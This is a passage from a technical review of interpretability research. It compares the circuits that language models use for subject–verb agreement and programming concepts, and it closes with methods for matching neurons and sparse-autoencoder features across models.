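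This may explain two results that seem to conflict. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies MIB's scores to agreement, which MIB itself doesn't cover, and reports CMDs of 0.03 to 0.05 for EAP-IG. On a different task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC at the size of ACDC's small circuits. In four Pythia models, the ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy and the EAP-IG circuits only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to do as well.

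### Agreement in attention heads

Agreement is hard to localize when attention heads are the circuit's only units. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) built a circuit for GPT-2 Small by adding heads one at a time as long as they improved accuracy. For singular subjects such as "Alice", 12 of the 144 heads reached 65% accuracy, close to the full model's 70%. For "Alice and Bob", 23 heads reached 53%, barely above guessing, while the full model reached 88%.

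The experiment ablated only heads and left the MLP blocks running, so the missing part must be among the ablated heads, although Africa suggests that plural agreement may also depend on MLP blocks. The greedy search could easily miss two heads that help only in combination, a possibility Africa also raises. "Alice and Bob" is also an unusual test of plurals, since neither noun is plural and the model has to combine them.

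### Agreement in SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used finer units. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They then treated each SAE feature as a unit in the model's computation, estimated its effect with integrated gradients and kept the features above a threshold. They used four sentence types:

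| Type | Prompt | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

On average, fewer than 100 units accounted for most of the model's performance on held-out sentences. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 units to account for half.

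For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues examined the features one by one and found two routes. In one, early features detect the subject's number, and later features promote verbs that match. The other starts the same way, but features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number to the end of the clause. The circuit for prepositional phrases overlapped considerably with this one. The circuits for the other two sentence types overlapped less, which makes sense because nothing in those sentences comes between the verb and its own subject.

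The account is plausible but incomplete. They used a high threshold to keep the number of features manageable, and the resulting circuit of 86 units had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it includes the strongest parts of the mechanism but leaves out most of it. They measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards and left the earlier layers intact, since those layers mostly handle specific words.

Some of the "units" are SAE reconstruction errors rather than features. The error at a given place counts as one unit, although it is a whole vector. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged performance. A count of under 100 units therefore understates the size of the SAE circuits compared with those made of neurons.

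### Agreement in hidden neurons

The comparison also depended on what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the vectors on which they had trained the SAEs. For MLP blocks, these coordinates are output dimensions. Arora and colleagues reran the agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B with hidden neurons instead, and this change produced the hundredfold reduction in circuit size.

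The distribution of scores helps explain the reduction. A circuit consists of the units with the highest attribution scores, so its size depends on how concentrated the scores are. Ten neurons are enough if each accounts for a tenth of the verb preference, but if the same effect is spread evenly over 1,000 output dimensions, the circuit needs nearly all of them. Arora and colleagues found more extreme scores among hidden neurons than among the alternatives. High-scoring hidden neurons were also spread across the network's layers, while high-scoring output dimensions were concentrated in the last two.

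With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons (roughly 10² in the abstract) then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences. Better attribution makes circuits smaller because noisy scores rank irrelevant neurons near the top, so a circuit needs more neurons to include all the useful ones. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. The advantage of hidden neurons over output dimensions also held in two Gemma 2 models.

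Arora and colleagues then looked at what the neurons in a larger circuit of 500 units respond to, using sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The neurons at the subject and the preposition were generally in middle layers and encoded the noun's number. For example, one in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. The neurons at the last word were in very late layers and encoded the number of the upcoming verb. One in layer 29 responds just before forms of "be" in several languages. However, many of the automatically generated descriptions of neurons are much less clear.

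Only MLP neurons were candidates for the circuit in this test. Attention stayed intact, so the circuit doesn't show which attention heads move information about grammatical number. Arora and colleagues also estimated connections between neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, far too many for a person to read as a diagram.

### Attribution graphs from transcoders

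A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that is trained to approximate an MLP block's output from its input, using a large set of sparse features. After replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For "The keys to the cabinet", such a graph could show whether a plural feature at "keys" contributes to a feature that makes "are" more likely.

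The best-known examples aren't about grammar, though. Arora and colleagues reproduced three of them with plain neurons: finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas, adding two numbers, and giving antonyms in several languages. Their results suggest that transcoders may not be necessary for a graph of this kind, but they didn't compare neurons with transcoders on subject–verb agreement.

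### How Pythia's agreement circuit changes during training

All these circuits come from fully trained models. Yao and colleagues tracked agreement during training, in Pythia-1b and in ten copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. Their main prompts contain a distractor, such as "doctors" in "The guard near the doctors". They used 400 pairs to find the units and another 192 to test them.

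The models learned agreement early in training. At step 512 of 143,000, they always gave the singular verb the higher probability. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both the singular and the plural version right. By this measure, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9% by step 2,000 and fell to 91.7% by the end of training. Pythia-1b fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, and its errors at the end were on sentences where the distractor had the opposite number from the subject.

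At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the hidden neurons at the subject with RelP and counted how many they needed for two effects. Setting the neurons to their averages had to remove at least half of the verb preference. Swapping in their values from the other sentence of the pair had to move the preference at least halfway to that sentence's. They also tested each attention head at the last word in both ways. In the table, a head's score is the smaller of its two effects. The medians for Pythia-410m leave out two models whose training was unstable:

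| Training step | Neurons, Pythia-410m (median) | Neurons, Pythia-1b | Pythia-1b, layer 15 head 7 | Pythia-1b, layer 13 head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 473 | 555 | 49% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 154 | 83 | 51% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 51 | 42 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 20 | 21 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 16 | 41 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 14 | 31 | 4% | 67% |

The number of neurons fell by more than 90% while accuracy stayed high. Most of the fall came before step 18,000, but the count later rose from 21 to 31 in Pythia-1b and from 24 to 58 in one of the smaller models. Some of these changes could be due to imprecision, because the researchers tested only neuron counts that were powers of two and interpolated between them. But that can't explain the drop from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen.

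Of the 21 neurons that Pythia-1b needed at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set of 31, but the head that carried their signal changed. Yao and colleagues traced the signal by swapping a neuron's value, then repeating the swap while holding one head's input from that position fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Early in training, the neurons fed the head in layer 15. Later they fed both that head and the one in layer 13, and by the end mostly the one in layer 13.

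Such changes are common in the smaller models but don't follow a fixed pattern. The leading head changed in six of the ten. The new leading head was in an earlier layer than the old one in three models, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. The final leading heads were all in the last third of the network.

The two unstable models had sudden setbacks in training, and the number of neurons they needed for agreement jumped at the same points. A circuit can change even while the behaviour stays stable. One of these models could do agreement throughout, but none of the 12 neurons it needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 it needed at the end.

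### The final circuit of 18 neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit for the fully trained Pythia-1b, partly by hand. They combined neurons that RelP ranked highly with a few found by another method, then removed the three least important of these 21 candidates. They acknowledge that this involved judgment calls and that the result may not be the smallest or best possible circuit.

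Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0), and respond to plurals. The head in layer 13 carries the signal to the last word, where the other eight neurons are, in layers 14 and 15. Three of these eight promote the right verb, and the other five have the opposite effect. One of the three raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have", and its average activation is 2.88 after plural subjects and about zero after singular ones.

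Swapping in the whole circuit's values from the other sentence moved the verb preference from +3.48 to −2.29, where the sentence itself would give −3.48:

$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 0.83$$

A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounted for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement.

The circuit doesn't explain where the plural signal comes from. Yao and colleagues excluded the MLP block in layer 0 because ablating it at the subject damaged the model's predictions generally. They suggest that this block may construct the number signal that the ten neurons then amplify. They also left out neurons at the preposition, although by the end of training the head was reading number from there too, with about half the effect of reading it from the subject.

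The circuit transfers well to most other sentences. "Ablation" is the share of the verb preference lost when the circuit is held at average values, and "swap" is the measure calculated above:

| Sentences | Ablation | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
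| From WikiText | 73% | 82% |

The swap gave similar results with new nouns and 36 new pairs of verbs, and with added adjectives or an opening phrase. The WikiText sentences, such as "The origins of Imagism are", come from Wikipedia articles, and the researchers wrote an opposite-number version of each. These sentences are more natural than the templates, but all 80 also start with "The" followed directly by the subject noun. They don't test pronouns, names or subjects joined by "and".

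The one clear failure was "The guard near the doctors often", where the swap score fell to 42% although the model still preferred the right verb as strongly as before. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last word may work only when that word belongs to a noun phrase. If so, the model must use other neurons to choose a verb after "often". The circuit would then cover agreement in only one position, and a full circuit for the concept would be larger.

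### Where the accounts agree

Three of these studies identify what individual units do, and they largely agree about the beginning and the end of the process:

| Model | Units | Subject's number | Transport | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SAE features | early features | features that detect clause boundaries | late features |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden neurons | middle-layer neurons | not among the units | neurons in the last layers |
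| Pythia-1b | Hidden neurons and heads | neurons in layers 1–12 | one head in layer 13 | neurons in layers 14–15 |

In each model, units at the subject represent its number and units at the end of the prompt favour matching verbs. The task doesn't require this, because a model could store number in a way that no small set of units captures. The three studies also suggest that the words just after the subject matter. Llama has number neurons at the preposition, Pythia-1b's head reads from it, and Pythia-70M has features that detect the start of the phrase.

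The studies disagree mainly about transport, and much of that disagreement comes from their choice of units. Arora and colleagues couldn't find a transport head because they searched only MLP neurons. Africa's search could find heads but not the neurons that supply them with number. Marks and colleagues broke attention outputs into features, so one head's contribution could appear as several features or as part of an error term. These differences don't show that the models move number in different ways.

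The sizes of the circuits are even harder to compare. The circuit has 18 neurons in Pythia-1b and 200 in Llama, but the models differ and so do the tests. Arora and colleagues ablated every MLP neuron outside the circuit, so the 200 were the only MLP neurons left working. Yao and colleagues mostly changed the circuit and left the rest of the model running. They also replaced the other neurons in the layers and positions they studied with values from random sentences, and the verb preference stayed between 3.5 and 3.7. But the MLP block in layer 0, the neurons at the preposition and all the other heads kept working normally, so a circuit for Pythia-1b that passed Arora and colleagues' stricter test would probably need more than 18 neurons.

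## Comparing two models through one shared list of concepts

The agreement circuits of Pythia and Llama are hard to compare because they came from different methods and different sets of sentences. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam avoids this by applying one procedure to two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, in two programming languages, Python and Rust. The main measure is again the concept fraction, the share of a concept's circuit that isn't also active for the bare keyword, with an activation threshold of 0.5.

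Wilam compares four sets of results, from two models in two languages, to separate possible causes. Wilam attributes a result to the task if it is similar in both models, and to the model if it differs between the models but not between the languages. Wilam uses this comparison to examine which concepts have their own units, which layers those units are in, and how the circuits grow from layer to layer.

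### Comparing ranks instead of units

A concept fraction doesn't depend on how a model's units are numbered, so Wilam can compare the two models' rankings of the same concepts with a Spearman correlation. The correlation can be positive even when the models agree on very little, as in this invented example with five Python concepts:

| Concept | Model A | Rank | Model B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
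| `import` | 0.31 | 1 | 0.14 | 2 |
| `while` | 0.09 | 2 | 0.15 | 1 |
| `print` | 0.03 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 |
| `list` | 0.02 | 4 | 0.06 | 4 |
| `len` | 0.01 | 5 | 0.07 | 3 |

The squared differences in rank sum to 10, so $\rho = 1 - 60/120 = 0.5$. The correlation is positive only because the keyword constructs rank above the builtins in both models. Within each of those two groups, the order in one model is the reverse of the order in the other.

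### Which concepts have units of their own

Wilam's correlations are 0.638 for the 58 Python concepts (rough 95% interval 0.45 to 0.77) and 0.673 for the 57 Rust concepts (0.49 to 0.80). Chance alone would produce correlations this strong less than once in ten million tries. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get dedicated circuitry.

The average scores show why the Python result is less impressive than it looks:

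| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained keyword constructs | 0.314 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Other keyword constructs | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Builtins (Python) or objects (Rust) | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.185 |

Python's builtins score low in both models. Wilam cites this as a sign that the method works, because builtins should score low, but they also make up 34 of the 58 concepts in the correlation. If all 24 constructs scored above all 34 builtins in both models and the scores were otherwise unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.73, higher than the one Wilam found. If a construct outscored a builtin only 90% of the time in each model, this difference alone would still produce a correlation of about 0.47.

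Some of the remaining order clearly differs between the models. In Qwen, the self-contained constructs score 3.5 times as high as the other constructs, while in DeepSeek they score slightly lower. Wilam doesn't report correlations within the groups, but anyone could calculate them, because the code release, *Atlas2x2*, points to tables with the concept-only and shared units for every combination of model and language. The six self-contained constructs are too few for a precise correlation, but the 18 other constructs and the 34 builtins would be informative.

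The Rust result is better evidence. Rust's objects, such as `Vec` and `Option`, score nearly as high as its keyword constructs, so the gap between the two groups probably explains much less of the correlation.

The prompts could also make the models agree, since a concept whose prompts end differently from its checkers could score high in any network. Running the procedure on a copy of each model with random weights would show how much of the ranking comes from the prompts. Agreement between the trained models would be meaningful to the extent that it exceeded this baseline.

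It's also unclear how high the correlation could have been. Wilam attributes the unexplained part to real differences between the models, but some of it must be noise. If two sets of prompts gave scores that correlated at only 0.8 within a single model, even two models with the same underlying ranking would correlate at about 0.8. Splitting each concept's prompts in half and comparing the two sets of scores would give the correlation within each model.

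### Which layers the units are in

The concept fraction peaks much later in Qwen than in DeepSeek:

| | Qwen (28 layers) | DeepSeek (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | around layer 19 (68% of depth) | layers 6–7 (19–22%) |
| Rust | around layer 17 (61%) | layers 6–7 (19–22%) |

The gap of 12 to 13 layers is 40% to 50% of a network's depth and appears in both languages. Wilam infers that the location of this processing is a property of the model. Wilam adds that the peak marks the layer with the cleanest signal, which isn't necessarily the layer with the most activity.

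The peak may also depend on the size of each layer's outputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a unit counts as concept-only if it outputs 0.6 when the concept is present and 0.4 when only the keyword is. If the layer's outputs were all twice as large, both values would exceed the threshold and the unit would count as shared. If they were half as large, neither value would exceed it and the unit would not be in the circuit. A layer can therefore have the highest concept fraction because its outputs happen to be the right size for the threshold.

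DeepSeek's results give a specific reason for concern, because its circuits for the six self-contained Python constructs are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12, well after the reported peak in layers 6 and 7. A nearly empty circuit can easily produce a high fraction, since one concept-only unit out of two gives 50%. The peak is an average over many concepts, and other circuits may be larger in those layers, but the comparison needs repeating with a threshold adjusted to each layer. Wilam's ablations can't settle this because they cover only Qwen on Python.

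### Where other studies find programming concepts

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) also found the later band in a Qwen model. It compared each model's activations for the same function written in five programming languages. Similarity was high in layers 8–15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (about 25–47% of the depth) and in layers 31–43 of 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (about 48–67%).

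But these are also the layers where Yin and colleagues found grammar hardest to detect. Their linear classifiers, trained to predict each token's node in the syntax tree, did best in the earliest layers and worst around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen. This may still be compatible with Wilam's findings. The classifiers' task is easy in early layers because a token like `while` nearly determines its own node, whereas Wilam's procedure removes units that respond to the keyword alone.

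High similarity is also a weak sign of shared meaning. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, even random pairs of code samples had an average similarity of at least 0.84 in every layer. Differences in program length also affected the scores. Their classifiers for the topic of a programming problem did best 50–60% of the way through the layers of both Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B, so Qwen isn't later than other models on every measure.

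Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, also found a common pattern in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers. In both models, most neurons that favour particular programming languages were in layers 0–4, with a smaller group in layers 18–22. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mainly in layers 29–31. The two models belong to the same family, so their agreement shows only that two models can share a layout.

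*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) offers the most relevant comparison, since it includes both of Wilam's models. The study looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks behind a model's choice between Python and another language. It copied activations from a prompt in the other language into a Python prompt, and compared the effect with that of random sets of components of the same size. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, only the PHP circuit, made up of the MLP blocks in layers 22–24 and a head in layer 27, beat the random sets. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had two circuits that did so, one with MLP blocks in layers 5 and 29 and the other with MLP blocks in layers 25 and 29.

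DeepSeek's units were therefore not in a single band, and some were later than Qwen's. But its circuits had very small effects, and neither model had a significant circuit when the search could keep only 12 candidates instead of 40. Choosing a language is also a different task from representing a loop. The study supports Wilam's advice to locate circuits again in each new model, but it doesn't support the idea that Qwen handles code structure late and DeepSeek handles it early.

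*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that many clusters in the early layers of code models form around shared lexical properties. The early signal in DeepSeek's layers 6 and 7 could therefore reflect differences in wording that the checkers missed. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied two newer models editing software. Middle layers gave the best predictions of whether the current code passed its tests, but not of whether it parsed, which is the property closest to grammar. The study sampled only five layers, so it could locate the signal only roughly.

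### How the circuits grow

For the third question, Wilam counts all the units in a circuit at each layer, including those that also respond to the bare keyword. In Qwen, the circuits for the six self-contained Python constructs suddenly grow in layers 2 and 3. In DeepSeek, they stay almost empty at first and then grow steadily from layers 10 to 12. A score comparing early layers with late ones ranges from 0.73 to 0.90 for the six constructs in Qwen and from 0.05 to 0.11 in DeepSeek. In the sparse Python model, the counts rose to a peak and then fell.

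Wilam sorted the circuits' growth curves into types, and the type was the same in both models for 88.6% of the Python concepts compared and 85.1% of the Rust ones. By this measure, circuits mostly grow the same way in the two models, and the main differences are in a small group of constructs. Wilam nevertheless concludes that the way circuits grow is specific to the model.

Those percentages should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, too. If 85% of the curves in each model had the same type, unrelated models would agree on about 75% of concepts. The percentages also can't have been calculated from the full lists, because 51 of 58 concepts would be 87.9% and 52 would be 89.7%.

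Qwen's early growth can't come only from larger outputs in layers 2 and 3, since Wilam found this type of curve for exactly those six Python constructs. The last token could still explain it, because a Python prompt can end with the word `break`, while a complete Rust loop ends with a closing brace. This might be why Rust's `break` doesn't show the same early growth in Qwen, even though it is just as self-contained. The only Rust concepts that show it are `use`, which imports names, and `super`, which refers to the enclosing module.

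### Higher scores in Rust

Rust has higher average concept fractions than Python in both models, 0.215 against 0.074 in Qwen and 0.201 against 0.097 in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes the difference to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes its constructs more distinctive and a model more likely to represent them separately from their keywords.

Most of the difference comes from comparing Rust's objects with Python's builtins, which aren't equivalents. The group averages make it possible to leave both out:

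| | All concepts | Keyword constructs only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Rust divided by Python | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek, Rust divided by Python | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Among self-contained constructs, Qwen's average is slightly lower in Rust. There is still a difference for the other constructs, but the prompts could contribute to it, because Rust code ends differently from Python code and the Rust circuits come from a different set of contexts.

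Wilam also finds that the increase is largest for concepts with low scores in Python. `return` scores 7.2 times as high in Rust as in Python, `for` 5.1 times and `if` 4.4 times. The increases for `while`, `break` and `continue` are modest, and Rust's `use` scores lower than Python's `import`. Wilam attributes this pattern to words like "for" and "if" being more ambiguous in Python.

However, the calculation itself produces some of this pattern. If every concept scored 0.22 in Rust, one that scored 0.03 in Python would show a 7.3-fold increase, and one that scored 0.31 would show a decrease. A better test of the explanation would compare the Rust scores with an independent measure of how ambiguous each keyword is.

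### Units shared between Python and Rust

To find out whether a model uses the same units in both languages, Wilam compared the seven pairs of equivalent constructs. For each layer, the sharing score is

$$\text{sharing} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{\min(|P|, |R|)}$$

where $P$ and $R$ are the concept-only units for the Python and Rust constructs. Averaged over layers, the scores were:

| Kind of construct | DeepSeek | Qwen |
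|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| Return | 50.3% | 17.7% |
| Type definition | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| Loop control | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Module import | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Function definition | 14.9% | 3.8% |
| Average | 38.7% | 19.9% |

Wilam counts a score above 10% as sharing, so all seven pass in DeepSeek and six pass in Qwen. With a cutoff of 15%, six would pass in DeepSeek and four in Qwen, although the paper describes the count as insensitive to the cutoff.

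The cutoff also isn't adjusted for the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets overlap, on average, by a fraction of the smaller set equal to the fraction of the layer that the larger set contains. If the larger set contains 10% of the layer, or about 360 of Qwen's 3,584 units, the average overlap is 10%. Some of Wilam's sets in Qwen are about that size, such as the Python sets for `break`, with 362 units in layer 19, and `try`, with 473 in layer 20. Others are much smaller, such as the set for `for`, with 44 units in layer 21.

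Real sets also overlap more than random ones, because some units respond to many concepts. In a separate analysis of Rust in Qwen, Wilam found that arbitrary groups of concepts had an average Jaccard index of 0.112 in layer 14. For two sets of equal size, this corresponds to a sharing score of about 20%, almost exactly Qwen's average for equivalent Python and Rust constructs. The comparison is rough because the 0.112 comes from a single layer and a single language, but Qwen's 20% could be the ordinary overlap between unrelated concepts.

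The natural control is to compare constructs that don't match, such as Python's `import` with Rust's `return`. The seven kinds of construct give 42 mismatched pairs. If the matched pairs scored clearly higher, the models would be sharing units for particular grammatical roles. The same control would help interpret Wilam's finding that DeepSeek shares 1.94 times as much as Qwen, which could result from larger sets in DeepSeek.

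The order of the seven kinds is similar in the two models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79. With only seven items, this is borderline evidence, and larger sets could again explain the similarity. Wilam suggests that function definitions score lowest in Qwen because Python marks a function's body by indentation and Rust uses braces. But loops and branches differ between the two languages in the same way, and they have some of the highest scores.

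Interventions in other models give better evidence that models use some of the same internal parts for different programming languages. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) tested this in StarCoderBase-1B by adding a vector to the model's activations to correct its predictions of variable types. Vectors built from TypeScript code worked nearly as well on Python as vectors built from Python code, and vice versa.

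The amount of sharing seems to vary between models. Yin and colleagues identified neurons that mattered especially for Python and set them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced performance on JavaScript tasks by 78%, compared with 9% for the same number of random neurons. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it reduced JavaScript performance by 1%.

Training data can also change the amount of sharing. *Parallel-SFT* (2026), a study of transfer between programming languages, compared models fine-tuned on different collections of code. Training on several languages brought a model's representations of equivalent programs closer together, even in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. Including translations of the same programs brought them even closer. A difference attributed to "the model" in Wilam's design could therefore come from the training data.

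### A cluster of Rust types and traits

Wilam's most surprising result is that nine Rust concepts have strongly overlapping concept-only units in Qwen's layer 14. The concepts are `Enum`, `Send`, `Option`, `Iterator`, `Copy`, `Eq`, `Drop`, `Debug` and `ToString`. Most of these are traits, which specify what operations or guarantees a type provides. Wilam says the nine belong to four syntactic categories but share a role in Rust's type system, and concludes that Qwen groups them by meaning.

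To test the group, Wilam calculated the average Jaccard index over its pairs, then did the same for 10,000 random groups of nine concepts. Three other groups went through the same test:

| Group | Average Jaccard index | Random groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and traits | 0.535 | 0.112 | below 0.001 |
| Data definition | 0.199 | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| Memory and ownership | 0.190 | 0.112 | 0.044 |
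| Control flow and modules | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.292 |

An index of 0.535 is far above 0.112, and the first result would easily remain significant after correcting for four tests. The second and third wouldn't, and Wilam calls them marginal.

But the test isn't fair, because the groups were suggested by clustering the same data. There are about nine billion ways to choose nine concepts from 57, so an algorithm that searches for tight groups will usually find one that looks exceptional beside random groups. A fairer test would shuffle the data, repeat the clustering each time and compare the tightest groups with those from the real data. Or Wilam could have defined the groups using half of the prompts and tested them on the other half.

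The group's members also don't fit the explanation very well. `Display`, `Hash`, `Default` and `Read` are traits too, but are in the data-definition group. `Debug` and `Display` do almost the same job, turning a value into text, so they should be together if Qwen grouped concepts by their role in the type system. The nine concepts might instead overlap because they have unusually large sets of units or because their prompts end in similar ways.

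Wilam didn't detect the cluster in DeepSeek. If the cluster does represent meaning, one model organises some content in a way the other doesn't. That doesn't fit well with Wilam's conclusion that models share the same content and differ only in how they organise the computation. However, the comparison used layer 14 in both models, which is twice as deep as DeepSeek's peak. Testing each model at its own peak would be fairer.

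### Two styles, or one difference between two models

Wilam combines the results into two processing styles, late and sharp for Qwen and early and smooth for DeepSeek:

| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Peak concept fraction | layers 17–19 | layers 6–7 |
| Growth of the six Python circuits | early spike | steady late climb |
| Rust type-and-trait cluster | found | not detected |
| Significant joint structure among related concepts | baseline | about three times as much |
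| Average Python–Rust sharing | 19.9% | 38.7% |

The paper describes six measurements as independent and highlights that they reduce to two styles. But five of them depend on which units pass the same threshold. If output size changed with depth differently in DeepSeek than in Qwen, the peak, the growth curves and the amount of overlap could all change together. The sixth measurement, agreement on growth types, is a single figure for the pair, so it can't distinguish one model from the other.

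Any list of differences between two models can be described as two styles. If Qwen had shared more between languages than DeepSeek, more sharing would have been counted as part of the late style. Wilam describes the variation between models as low-dimensional, but two models can't show this because any two points lie on a single line.

Wilam acknowledges some of these limits. In the paper, "task-determined" means only that a result was similar in these two models, and "model-determined" could refer to their data, architecture, training or random starting point. Both models also learned largely from public code, so they might agree because their data was similar rather than because of the task.

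A third model would test whether the measures go together. Wilam predicts that a model with an early peak should also have smooth growth, coarser clusters and more sharing between languages. A model with an early peak and little sharing would count against the division into two styles. A match would be modest evidence, because with four measures that each have two possible outcomes, a model would fit one of the styles by chance one time in eight, and more often if the measures share a common cause. The test therefore needs a threshold adjusted to each layer, and cutoffs for "early" and "late" that Wilam fixes in advance.

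If the peak reflects how Qwen2.5-Coder's developers train their models, it should again be at 60–70% of the depth in the 14B version. Comparing models that differ only in their random seed, like the ten copies of Pythia-410m that Yao and colleagues used for English agreement, would show how far the peak moves when the data and architecture stay the same.

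## Matching the parts of one model to the parts of another

Wilam's rankings can show that Qwen and DeepSeek both have dedicated units for `import`, but not which of DeepSeek's units correspond to which of Qwen's. Without knowing this, nobody can check whether plural detectors feed the same kind of verb-promoting neurons in both models. Researchers have tried to match units across models by pairing those that are active on the same text, by training one dictionary of features on several models together, and by learning a map from one model's circuit to another's.

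### Neurons that respond to the same text

The simplest approach is to run two models on the same text, record every neuron's value at each token, and look for pairs of neurons, one from each model, whose values rise and fall together. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) did this with models trained for the same task on different data and from different initial weights. It ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other models, on the hypothesis that neurons shared by several models are the important ones.

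When a neuron is compared with thousands of others, its highest correlation will be fairly large even if the neurons are unrelated. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* corrects for this by randomly rotating the second model's layer and finding the highest correlation again. The rotated layer has the same information, but its axes are no longer neurons. If a neuron's highest correlation is 0.80 before rotation and 0.25 after, its excess correlation is 0.55. A neuron counts as universal if its average excess correlation is above 0.5.

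In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (just over 1%) passed this test against four copies trained from other random seeds, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small. Some of these neurons are grammatical, responding to negation, plurals or particular verb forms, and they occur throughout the network.

Matching neurons one to one misses signals that the two models divide differently among their neurons, so the low percentage doesn't mean that the models handle grammar differently. Suppose one model's plural neuron equals the sum of two independent neurons with equal variance in another. Its correlation with either one is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. If the rotated baseline is 0.25, the excess is 0.46 and the neuron fails the test.

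*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed five copies of GPT-2 Small during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at step 100,000 to 5.7% at step 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal later. The paper reports that zeroing all the non-universal neurons barely changes the model's predictions. This is hard to believe as stated, since they make up about 94% of the MLP neurons. Ablating equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons in each layer would be a better comparison.

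Yao and colleagues' ten copies of Pythia-410m would allow a direct test on agreement. The typical copy needs 14 neurons at the subject, and researchers could check whether these have counterparts in the other copies more often than their neighbours do. They would need to calculate the correlations on subject nouns, because ordinary text consists mostly of other words.

### Matching SAE features

Sparse autoencoders should make matching easier if their features are less polysemantic than neurons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one model with the most correlated feature in another, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. One of their measures computes the distance between every two features within each model, then correlates these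 distances across the two models. If the plural-noun feature is close to the plural-verb feature and far from the comma feature in both models, the score goes up. Rotating one model's space doesn't affect the score because it leaves these distances unchanged.

The paired features were arranged much more similarly than randomly paired ones in the middle layers of several pairs of models. But Lan and colleagues kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five most activating tokens. This filter favours features for particular words. It might remove a feature for "subject of the sentence", because the tokens that activate it most could differ between models.

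*Towards Universality* (Wang et al., 2024) also paired features by their activations. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that transformers share mechanisms with Mamba, an architecture that doesn't use attention. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) points out that this kind of matching needs a shared tokenizer and matches only a minority of features.

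A feature in one model that has no match in another is weak evidence that the two models differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds, and in Llama 3 8B they shared only 30% of their features. A comparison between models should therefore also report how well two SAEs trained on the same model match.

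### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of features for both models. It reads the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of the two models on the same text and reconstructs both from a single list of feature values:

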